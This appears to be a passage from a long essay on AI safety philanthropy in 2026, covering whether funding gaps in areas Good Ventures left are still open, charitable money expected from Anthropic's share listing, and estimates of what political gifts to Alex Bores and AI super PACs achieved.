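| Merit | Strong | 0.8 |
| Unknown, with an even chance that it was merit or capacity | Some | About 1.03 |

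If the large funder's next-best grant is worth 1, a donor who knows only that somebody refused a proposal has almost no advantage left, but regains all of it on learning that the funder lacked the capacity to assess the proposal. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above its bar get rejected or wait too long because staff had no time to assess them.

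Legal restrictions explain a funder's decision not to support a candidate only if they apply to that funder. If political advisers with willing donors have considered a candidate and passed, they rejected the candidate on merit or something close to it.

Donors can often find out more about a project than they do. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* notes that other funders often don't ask whether the Long-Term Future Fund has rejected a project. A donor could ask the applicant where else they applied, and for permission to ask each funder whether it had assessed the work. A funder can answer that without revealing anything confidential.

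Caution can also delay grants unnecessarily. In one of the listed cases, the grantmaker started to investigate minor worries about an applicant, but another funder paid first, apparently without the same checks, and none of the worries came true.

A commenter from Manifund argued that early grants should work like early investments in start-ups, where one huge success makes up for many failures. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all 100 does a net 600 units of good. If instead two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does a net 1,000 units of harm, and careful screening matters a great deal. The commenter suspected that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. That seems more likely for technical research than for public advocacy, where a clumsy campaign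 can set back other people's work.

An individual who makes three gifts a year also gets very little feedback from a strategy like this. After five years of failures, they couldn't tell bad luck from bad judgement. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* reports that almost all of its author's friends who know a lot about donating regret the gifts they made until recently. These friends are one person's circle, and they may regret those gifts only because they have since found much better ones. Their regret still supports the essay's advice that poorly informed donors should generally wait until they know more. This advice conflicts with *We need unhobbled donors*, which calls for giving as early as possible.

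### What would have to be true

The sceptics don't need every gift by an individual to be wasted. They need the answers to three questions to go mostly their way.

1. Are the gaps still open? The sceptics are right if good projects in the areas Good Ventures left can now get money elsewhere at close to Good Ventures' own bar. They are wrong if strong groups still cut work for lack of money after other funders have had time to respond.
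2. Did political gifts change anything? No fund can replace capped gifts to candidates, so here the sceptics need the gifts themselves to have achieved little, because the money didn't affect who won, the winners did nothing about AI, or the giving provoked a backlash that cost more than it gained.
3. Do well-connected people choose small grants better than a large funder chooses its last ones? The sceptics are right if these grants do no more good per dollar once somebody has counted the failures and set aside the projects that other funders would soon have paid for.

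## Whether the gaps of 2024 are still open

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy added a comment to its announcement of the previous year's exits, saying that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of how humanity should handle very large changes like advanced AI. It would decide on these case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't think this was a huge change in practice, since it was already directing more money from other donors. It didn't mention the rationality community or high school outreach in the comment.

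A funder can be open to recommendations and still not make the grants. A day later, in its call for more funders, Coefficient Giving still named conservative groups as an example of what might not suit Good Ventures. Its staff may have drafted that passage before the change, but a conservative group reading both posts could not have been confident of a grant.

### Digital minds

Other donors had moved into this area before Good Ventures came back. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (May 2025) announced a consortium led by Longview, with Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund (a US grantmaker). It offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing career, and grants for applied work. Longview ran a second call in 2026 and extended the deadline by two weeks to 24 July (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, 2026). The extension might mean Longview wanted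 more good applications than it had, though funders extend deadlines for other reasons too.

Longview also has a separate fund for digital minds, and Manifund lists AI welfare among Macroscopic's main interests. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field's year, mentions a much larger sum, more than $600 million over ten years from the Astera Institute. But that money is for neuroscience research on how brains produce consciousness, so little of it is likely to help people who want to study AI systems.

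Several institutions now fund work on digital minds, so a donor who gives today mostly adds to their support, whereas one who gave in late 2024 was filling a gap. Some gaps remain. A researcher who had a good idea in August 2026 had just missed Longview's call and might have to wait until the next summer. Funding can also be short-lived. The Navigation Fund committed to sustaining Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare, which Good Ventures had also stopped funding, but only through 2026. A group in that position still depends on one dominant funder and has to worry about renewal.

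### The rationality community

The biggest change here came from Moskovitz himself. In mid-2026 Habryka launched a platform on which funders share applications and expert assessments and split the cost of grants. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) listed about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. With the smaller funders, the total was about $24 million. All of this was tentative, because funders could withdraw until the recommendations, due around 23 October.

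This is surprising, because Moskovitz and Habryka had argued in public about what Habryka called a blacklist. It doesn't mean that Moskovitz is funding LessWrong again, because each funder on the platform chooses which assessors to follow. The assessors include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which is on Todd's list of excluded groups, but Moskovitz could follow others and give nothing to the groups that Good Ventures dropped.

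The platform could still help Lightcone's own finances. It charges a 3 percent fee, or $600,000 on a $20 million round. Four rounds of that size a year would bring in $2.4 million, before discounts for large funders and the cost of running the platform. Lightcone Infrastructure asked for about $2 million to get through 2026, so donors considering a gift for 2027 may want to ask how much of its budget the fee is likely to cover.

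The other dropped groups vary in how much they need money. One donor who writes about AI risk charities described Lightcone, Palisade Research and PauseAI as short of money in 2026, but thought MIRI might be an exception. MIRI's supporters also have some influence over money outside Good Ventures. Soares, for example, was one of the assessors in Tallinn's 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

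Donors who give at least $100,000 a year can join Habryka's platform, where the rule for splitting costs helps them fill gaps almost automatically. Funders who want the same project pay in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million, a smaller donor brings $100,000, and both want a project to receive $100,000, the smaller donor pays about $990 and Tallinn pays the rest. This leaves most of the smaller donor's money for projects that no larger funder in the round wants as much. The rule has this effect whether or not the larger funders are right to value those projects less.

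### Right-of-centre policy and the missing list of referrals

The late 2024 debate between Muehlhauser and Habryka about this area is still the best starting point because nobody has published the data that would settle it.

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures. Over the past year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. He said the scarce resource in right-of-centre AI policy was good projects. Habryka estimated that about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, and he believed that most of the grants it couldn't place with Good Ventures went unfunded. Muehlhauser replied that the 95 percent figure was wrong, including for his own AI governance and policy team.

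The dispute over the percentage is partly about how much credit an adviser deserves. Habryka wanted to count only money that donors would not have given anyway. For one project with about $20 million a year of outside money, he gave Open Philanthropy half the credit, or $10 million. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so he thought it would take three such projects a year to bring the outside share to 5 percent.

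Open Philanthropy says that about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024 came from other donors. If Open Philanthropy gets half the credit for that money, Good Ventures' share is 85 ÷ (85 + 7.5), or 92 percent. Habryka offered to bet that the share was above 90 percent, and on these numbers he would win unless Open Philanthropy deserved more than about 63 percent of the credit. In 2025, roughly $200 million of $1 billion came from other donors, so the same half credit puts Good Ventures' share at 89 percent.

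So Habryka's estimate was probably close for the organisation as a whole, but most of that money had nothing to do with AI. He conceded that the share could be substantially lower for Muehlhauser's team, whose grants he knew much less about. The overall percentage is nearly irrelevant to their actual disagreement, which was about right-of-centre policy.

A donor needs to know how many strong projects went unfunded. Muehlhauser said that other donors declined most of the recommendations they received, but the groups often got funded in the end. Both can be true. If Open Philanthropy takes a project to five donors, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will fund it. If all five have the same tastes, the chance is only 20 percent.

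Coefficient Giving could settle much of this by publishing totals for each area, without naming any applicants:

- how many projects its staff rated above their bar but couldn't fund through Good Ventures
- how many of those found another funder, for how much of their budget and after how long
- how many of those funders say they would have paid without the recommendation.

Even these totals would not measure everything Habryka complained about. He thought staff considered whether any funder was available before deciding to assess a project, so an area with no willing funders would produce few referrals and look as if it had few good projects. He also thought the exclusion discouraged people from starting right-leaning groups. If so, the shortage of money partly caused the shortage of projects that Muehlhauser saw. Muehlhauser responded by inviting anyone who wanted to start such a group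 to apply, and said Open Philanthropy had consistently been able to find funding for this work.

Some money seems to have come from elsewhere. Longterm Wiki, which keeps records of grants, lists one from Tallinn's 2025 round that went through the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank on Todd's list. But Tallinn's fund had already given the foundation $189,000 in July 2023, before the exits, so he was an existing supporter, not a replacement. Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which should help it meet more of the people Habryka thought it was missing.

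The gap is probably narrower than in 2024, and what remains depends mostly on knowing the right people. A donor could still do a lot of good by giving $50,000 to a capable conservative before any group exists, but advisers with much more money have already looked at the established groups.

### How much other donors' money has grown

Todd estimated that excluded groups faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher when they could reach about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share had fallen to about 62 percent by the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, and other funders supplied about 38 percent.

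By the rough rule that reconciled Todd's two numbers, a group with access to a quarter of the money faces a bar four times higher, and one with access to 38 percent faces a bar about 2.6 times higher, a fall of about a third. Reducing Todd's range by a third leaves excluded groups with a bar roughly 1 to 2 times as high as Good Ventures'. A $10,000 gift to one of these groups that did as much good as $15,000 to $30,000 of Good Ventures' next-best grants would now do as much as $10,000 to $20,000.

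This update is crude because it assumes that all the money outside Coefficient Giving is open to the excluded groups, which overstates what is available to them. It also assumes that the number of good projects has grown at the same rate inside and outside Good Ventures' scope. I trust the direction of the update much more than its size.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds are a more direct test, but they suggest that the gaps are still open. After the fund allocated about $34.9 million of Tallinn's money in 2025, its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed groups that its assessors would have given more. The next year's main round came to $63.64 million, with Moskovitz as a second donor. In July, before the recommendations came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the assessors, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the opportunities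 were much better than before and that he would happily have seen his choices receive "vastly more money" than would be available in the round.

Mowshowitz has served on four of these rounds, so he has a good basis for comparison. But even after an initial filter, he and his colleagues had more than 200 applications to assess. The fund expects assessors to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He already knew many of the groups and spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, but still felt short of time. His report is good evidence that plenty of plausible projects lacked money, but weaker evidence of how many would still seem worth funding after careful review.

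### Anthropic's listing

The largest potential source of new money is Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Many of its early employees have ties to effective altruism. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

That money went to the company. The charitable money comes from shares that the company, its staff and its founders have promised to give away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the separate pledges. The table values the first three at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 and the founders' pledge at the $83 offer price.

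| Source | Rough value | When the money can move | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | An outside estimate of pledges |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $49 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts | Company scheme, one or three shares for each pledged |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable | Company has already contributed the shares |
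| Seven co-founders' pledges of 80 percent of their equity | $112 billion | Partly after about 180 days, the rest within a year | Not legally binding |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation scheme. No one knows how much of their money will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare groups are also hoping for it. The employees' shares and the match together are worth about $70 billion, so even 1 percent would be $700 million, more than a third of the total in Manifund's table of funders for 2026.

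Very little of this money has reached charities yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The restriction lasts up to 180 days, until about mid-May, but could end sooner. Employees may then put shares into donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year.

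This makes gifts in the next six months or so unusually useful to a group that would otherwise have to lay people off. A reader of Lightcone's 2026 appeal thought it would be sad to "let Lightcone die just before the cavalry arrives". A donor with $20,000 might pay a researcher's salary for a few months until richer donors can act. The plan fails if those donors choose other causes or take years to decide. In Pollard's article, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, though he expects more urgency from people who became rich through AI.

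Whether the new money closes the gaps also depends on how it is given. Coefficient Giving has funds open to people giving more than $250,000 a year, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that these would appeal to employees with plenty of money and little free time. Gifts through these funds could pay for work that Coefficient Giving's staff like but Good Ventures doesn't. They wouldn't do much for a small project that the staff have no time to assess.

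Employees' money might not reach other gaps. Evaluators that test Anthropic's models may have to turn it down. Groups that want to halt the development of advanced AI can't rely on donations from people whose wealth depends on it, although some employees may well support them.

Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, another area Good Ventures left in 2024. He told Pollard that he expected quite a lot of new support for animal advocacy, with midsize donors playing an outsize role, but he had connected with only a couple of Anthropic employees. Many AI safety groups must be in roughly the same position, with good reason to expect more money but no commitments that would let them hire.

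### Whether money or good projects are scarcer

Some people in the field now say that AI safety research has more money than it can use well. The strongest evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, through gifts and investments, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. It also describes dozens of organisations that should exist but don't, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

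A reader who had assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that money was so plentiful. He said five organisations still had funding gaps and could each use another $10 million: Palisade, the model evaluators Apollo and METR, the research fellowship MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year.

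Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money. These reasons have very different implications for an individual donor.

- The group wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer. A gift here adds the most, and may let the group accept more from Good Ventures as well.
- The group could do some good with the money, but less than Coefficient Giving's other options would. No large funder will replace the gift, but it is worth less than 1 in the funging formula unless Coefficient Giving has misjudged the work.
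- The group has only recently found a use for more money, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- The group is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

In the last two cases a gift mainly buys time. Muehlhauser added that sometimes a group has just won a large grant and the news hasn't spread. A donor can check for this with one email.

A list of unmet budgets therefore can't show by itself that money is scarce, because almost any ambitious organisation can describe something it would do with another $10 million. The list is more persuasive when a group has cut work it was doing well, or when several informed funders have looked at the plan and run out of money while they still wanted to fund it, as seems to have happened to Mowshowitz.

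The claim that money is plentiful looks right for the field's leading organizations. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. A $10,000 gift to Redwood would equal about 0.03 percent of one year of its grant. Todd's list in early 2025 included technical safety groups of this kind because Open Philanthropy was probably giving them too little. In its call for funders later that year, Coefficient Giving admitted it had been slow to increase this funding and said it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of the work. Donors to that fund helped fill a gap before the large funder agreed that it existed, but the recent grants show how quickly such a gap can close.

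Little-known groups with small proposals may be worse off than before. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time creating organisations, which takes much more work per dollar. It now makes decisions faster, and approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. But few applicants have comparable credentials, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the work it considers most important.

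The gaps caused by Good Ventures' preferences have therefore shrunk considerably, while those caused by a shortage of staff have probably grown. This favours donors who can judge a small project themselves over donors who give to whatever Good Ventures left. The table gives a best guess for each area in late 2026.

| Area | Status in 2024 | Status in late 2026 | Main evidence | Is a gift still likely to add something? |
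|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Good Ventures would not fund it | Open to recommendations, with several other funders | Two calls led by Longview | A little, mainly between calls or for very small projects |
| Macrostrategy | Good Ventures had stopped funding some of it | Case by case | October 2025 update | Probably, but the evidence is thin |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Good Ventures excluded some kinds | Case by case, with other donors available | Muehlhauser's and Habryka's conflicting accounts | Yes, for donors who know promising founders |
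| Rationality community | Good Ventures had left | No announced return, but Moskovitz listed as a funder of Habryka's platform | Habryka's list of funders and Lightcone's appeal | Yes for Lightcone, less clearly for MIRI |
| High school outreach | Good Ventures had stopped funding some of it | No announced return | Absence from the October 2025 update | Probably, if the programme is good |
| Established technical safety groups | Probably underfunded | Very large grants | Redwood's and Epoch AI's grants | Very little |
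| Agent foundations | Mostly below Open Philanthropy's bar | No announced change | Open Philanthropy's judgement of merit | Yes, but only worthwhile if that judgement was wrong |
| Think tanks outside the US | Many avoided American money | More European money | Growth of Macroscopic and Astralis | Yes, for local donors |
| Evaluators and others that limit Good Ventures' share | Short of independent money | Still short of it | Muehlhauser's first reason | Yes, for large donors without ties to AI companies |

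## What political gifts achieved in the 2026 elections

New funders can close the other gaps, but not the one in capped gifts to candidates. It's hard to tell, though, whether filling that gap does any good. Alex Bores's run for Congress is the best case to examine because a supporter published a detailed estimate, eight months before the vote, of the effect each dollar would have.

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a bill to make developers of the most advanced AI models follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. The governor signed a weakened version in December 2025. On 20 October 2025, Bores announced a run for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. The same day, Eric Neyman urged people who cared about AI safety to give Bores $7,000, the legal maximum, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE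 Act* (Neyman, 2025). Neyman was putting together a group to find and rank political donations, and planned to give that amount himself.

### Neyman's estimate

The district is so Democratic that whoever won the June primary was almost certain to win the seat. A gift could change the result only if Bores would otherwise have narrowly lost the primary. Neyman estimated the chance of that, and the price of the missing votes, in four steps:

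1. He expected about 90,000 votes. As a rough start, he treated every winning margin from 0 to 30 percentage points as equally likely, so the chance of a margin under one point was 1 in 30. Bores had a 2 in 3 chance of finishing in the top two, and an even chance of being the one who just lost, which makes 1 in 90. A slightly better model gave a higher figure, and Neyman settled on a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.
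2. He guessed that $300 of advertising would win one more vote. This was three times his usual figure for a primary, because New York is expensive and he expected a well-funded race. A thousand votes would then cost $300,000 and add 1.6 points to Bores's chance of winning, which is about $190,000 per point.
3. Early money does more, because unions and politicians prefer to endorse somebody who looks able to win. Neyman counted a first-day dollar as worth 2.5 dollars given in 2026, and a dollar given later in 2025 as worth 2. The first-day price of a point fell to about $75,000.
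4. A large total might provoke Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, into spending more against Bores. Neyman took off 10 percent for this, which brought the price to about $85,000 on the first day and $105,000 for the rest of 2025.

A $3,500 gift on the first day therefore raised the candidate's chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,400. The second $3,500 also added to the first-day total, which might impress endorsers, and Neyman thought donors were 80 percent likely to get it back, so its expected cost was well below $3,500.

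Neyman made another chain of guesses to estimate the value of Bores winning. He thought the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent) would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government generally made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed a tenth of that difference to Congress, and guessed that having Bores there would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He then doubled the result because Bores might later hold a higher office, such as a cabinet post. The estimated reduction in risk is 5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.02 percentage points, or 2 basis points.

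At $85,000 per point, the whole seat costs $8.5 million in gifts, or about $4 million per basis point of risk reduction. One reader compared this with $100 million per basis point, which he had seen described as a good bet. Stein-Perlman's bars are stricter, at about $7 million per basis point for political gifts and $30 million for charities, although he measures improvement in the future as a whole, not just lower risk. A first-day gift to Bores cleared the political bar, but not by much.

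Neyman also guessed that $8.5 million could instead start about ten careers in AI policy. He thought these would probably do substantially less good than Bores would in Congress.

The second chain is much weaker than the first because it depends on whether one member makes Congress 2 percent better, which, unlike turnout or the price of advertising, nobody can measure. One commenter was also troubled that Bores had described safety as a way to win the AI race, and thought he might help pass modest rules while making strong ones less likely. If so, part of the 2 basis points should count against him.

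### Checks and revisions before the vote

A donor who writes about AI risk charities thought the first chain's structure was very reasonable but its numbers were too precise, so they rebuilt it with ranges in place of most of Neyman's single numbers. Neyman had been 50 percent confident that a point cost between $40,000 and $170,000 on the first day. For money given later in 2025, the rebuilt chain's 50 percent range was $36,000 to $380,000.

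Most of that width came from uncertainty about the price of a vote. After reading the political science literature for 15 minutes, the donor had a range for that price that spanned a factor of ten, and thought another 5 to 10 hours of reading would narrow it. The donor also suspected that allowing 10 percent for retaliation was too little.

In December Neyman estimated that a gift to Bores that month would do about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing AI from taking over, his estimate was about 10 times.

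Those two figures differ because he thinks there is a 75 percent chance that AI never takes over, but only a 20 percent chance that the future then goes extremely well. On those numbers, adding a percentage point to the second chance does 3.75 times as much good as adding one to the first (0.75 ÷ 0.2). He thought an honest and competent legislator would help with both. Even the lower figure is far above the 2.13 that a political gift needs in the worst tax case earlier, so tax is unlikely to change the answer for anyone who accepts his premises.

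By April the price had gone up a lot, as Neyman explained in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026).

| When the donor gave | Neyman's chance that Bores would win | Cost of one more point | What $3,500 bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | 20% | $85,000 | 0.04 points |
| Rest of 2025 | 20% | $105,000 | 0.03 points |
| April 2026 | 30% | Just under $350,000 | Just over 0.01 points |

Three changes explain nearly all of this drop. The race looked closer, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable. Both sides were spending more than Neyman had expected, and he had become a little more doubtful about campaign spending in general, so each dollar bought about 2.5 times fewer votes. The last fundraising reporting period before the primary had also closed, so donations no longer had the extra benefit of being early, which lowered their value by another factor of about 2.5. The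 new estimate is therefore 0.04 × 1.5 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.01.

If winning was still worth 2 basis points, each basis point now cost about $17 million, well above Stein-Perlman's political bar. Neyman still called Bores the best opportunity because he thought a win would be worth more than before. Leading the Future had made Bores its first target, and Neyman's friends in Washington told him that members of Congress were being warned to avoid AI safety or risk the same treatment. A Bores victory would have made that threat look empty. Neyman gave no new figure, but a win would have had to be worth about 5 basis points to meet the bar.

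Supporters with no money to spare could achieve about as much by volunteering. Neyman guessed that a $3,500 donation won five votes, and that phoning or canvassing strangers won one vote for every 5 to 10 hours. Volunteers who talked to people they already knew in the district might win a vote an hour.

### The June primary

Bores lost the Democratic House primary in NY-12 on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. CBS News projected Lasher's win in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). With 87 percent of ballots counted, Lasher had 40,106 votes (39.1 percent) and Bores had 35,822 (35 percent), according to Strauss's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026).

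Bores's loss is weak evidence about whether Neyman's forecast was right. If Neyman gave Bores a 30 percent chance of winning and a sceptic gave him 10 percent, then Neyman thought a loss was 70 percent likely and the sceptic thought it was 90 percent likely, so the loss favours the sceptic's forecast by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss is even weaker evidence about what the gifts did, since nobody saw the same primary without them.

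We can still compare parts of Neyman's model with the partial count. Bores did better than Neyman first guessed, which was about 25 percent to Lasher's 35. Turnout was also higher than Neyman assumed, since the count implies a total of about 118,000 votes. A thousand votes are less likely to decide the result in a larger electorate, which makes each gift worth about a quarter less than Neyman estimated.

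The gap was 4,284 votes, with some ballots still to count. If each gift gained five votes, closing it would have taken about 860 more people giving $3,500 each, about $3 million in total.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Donors were paying for the difference between Bores and Lasher, and an estimate that compares Bores with a typical member of Congress overstates that difference. If Lasher turns out to be half as useful as Bores would have been, the first-day price per basis point doubles to $8.5 million, which is above Stein-Perlman's bar. Lasher doesn't take office until January 2027, and promising to work on AI safety is much easier than spending political capital on it, as Bores had. Bores's campaign may also have pushed Lasher to talk about AI safety, in which case the gifts achieved something even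 though Bores lost.

### Super PAC money and the choice of race

Published totals for outside spending on Bores differ by millions of dollars, mostly because they stop at different dates. A count in early June put spending by all outside groups, for and against him, at about $12 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports $21.3 million from the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, based on federal filings through October. Stan reports more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him, or about $23 million in total.

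Sledge's total is the most reliable because it comes directly from the filings. If Leading the Future's share was $8.1 million, Public First spent about $13 million. Stan may have rounded up or included spending by some of Public First's allies.

Anthropic's staff had given Bores $186,000 in capped gifts by the end of March, about 1.4 percent of the $13 million that Public First spent on him. Some of Public First's money surely paid for advertising that the campaign would otherwise have bought itself, which is a large part of why Neyman cut his estimate from twelve votes per $3,500 to five.

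Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who now runs an AI safety advocacy group, said in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and super PAC help second. An outside group can make a mistake that the candidate can't correct. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.

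Neyman allowed for the possibility that the gifts would provoke attacks. He assumed an 80 percent chance that Leading the Future would attack Bores anyway, and that another $1 million on the first day would raise that chance by only 5 points. He also assumed a fresh attack would cost about $2 million. Using the $8.1 million that Leading the Future actually spent raises his allowance for retaliation from 8.5 percent (which he had rounded up to 10) to about 16 percent, but barely changes the price of a point. The bigger uncertainty is the 5-point estimate, which nobody can check.

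Neyman thought the attacks even raised Bores's chances by bringing him national press coverage. Neyman also thought Leading the Future mainly wanted to claim credit for a loss that was likely anyway, so that other politicians would be afraid to regulate AI. This plan doesn't seem to have worked very well. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to the group, partly because his staff revolted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

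Most of Lasher's advantages were things money couldn't buy quickly. Nadler wanted Lasher to succeed him, and Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who had both employed Lasher, endorsed him. Bloomberg also promised $5 million. If he spent all of it, outside money for and against Bores was roughly even.

Carrick Flynn, who had worked on pandemic preparedness, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with about $13 million behind him, much of it from FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and came second in the Democratic primary. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* is optimistic, arguing that he did this well despite several mostly avoidable handicaps, such as having no political record. Bores had a strong record and about as much friendly super PAC money, and he also came second. The two races suggest that experience helps less than Flynn's supporters hoped if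 a rival has the local party's support, though they are too few to establish a rule.

Political scientists generally doubt that donations change election results much, according to a commenter quoted in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*. The effect is hard to measure because donors like to back candidates who are already likely to win, so a simple comparison of money and votes overstates it.

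Spending should matter more in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. Neyman guessed that an extra vote costs about $2,500 in a close general election, compared with his original estimate of $300 in Bores's race, so a $3,500 gift would win one or two votes instead of twelve. The donor who rebuilt his model looked at several studies and found his usual figure of $100 per vote reasonable for an average race, but had low confidence in any exact number.

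### How much individuals gave

Anthropic employees had made 302 gifts to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, some of whose staff had given to the same candidates, but anyone can check the count against public filings.

Donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, so there were only about 70 of them. The median donor gave $6,500, and the three largest donors supplied about a third of the money by giving to many campaigns. About a third of the $880,000 went to Bores, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, who received more than $110,000.

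By Neyman's 2025 cost estimates, $186,000 raised Bores's chance of winning by about two percentage points. That is a lot for a few dozen people, but it would leave the result unchanged about 98 times out of 100.

OpenAI's employees gave less, making 162 gifts worth more than $300,000 in total, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the company's top donors had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped pay for the attacks on him.

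Curi puts total spending by AI safety groups and individual donors for candidates of both parties at $48 million by mid-October. One of those donors, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, gave to both Democrats and Republicans. He said he stepped in because politicians would stay silent if they feared a rich and ruthless opponent.

By November the safety side had spent more than the industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending at $27.9 million by super PACs on the industry's side and $44.4 million by those that want stricter rules, or $72.3 million together. Stan cites another tracker with a total of $79 million across 68 seats. The two trackers probably differ in which groups they include. Both totals are far below the $180 million in donations to industry-affiliated groups that the Campaign Legal Center counted, because that figure covers all money raised, including any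 not spent on races.

### The November results

Neither network spent much on races that could have changed which party controlled Congress. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, and that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan.

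A super PAC that backs safe candidates gets grateful members of Congress and an impressive win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that this win rate means little. The cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The table gives the general-election results that Gage lists by name, without Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

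| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None listed |
| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None listed |
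| Leading the Future, Republicans | None outside safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

Leading the Future lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive. The most expensive was Graham's Senate run, on which it spent $4.8 million according to press reports and $3.2 million according to the filings Gage used. Public First did better, but guessing by party alone would have correctly predicted 12 of these 13 results.

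*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Ricketts, the exception in the table, had almost $13.5 million of help from the cryptocurrency industry, so the roughly $250,000 from Public First's Republican super PAC probably made little difference.

A third set of groups tried to defeat candidates they saw as too close to the AI industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. But the swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million, partly from people who work in AI. Some Democrats objected that its attacks on members of their party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

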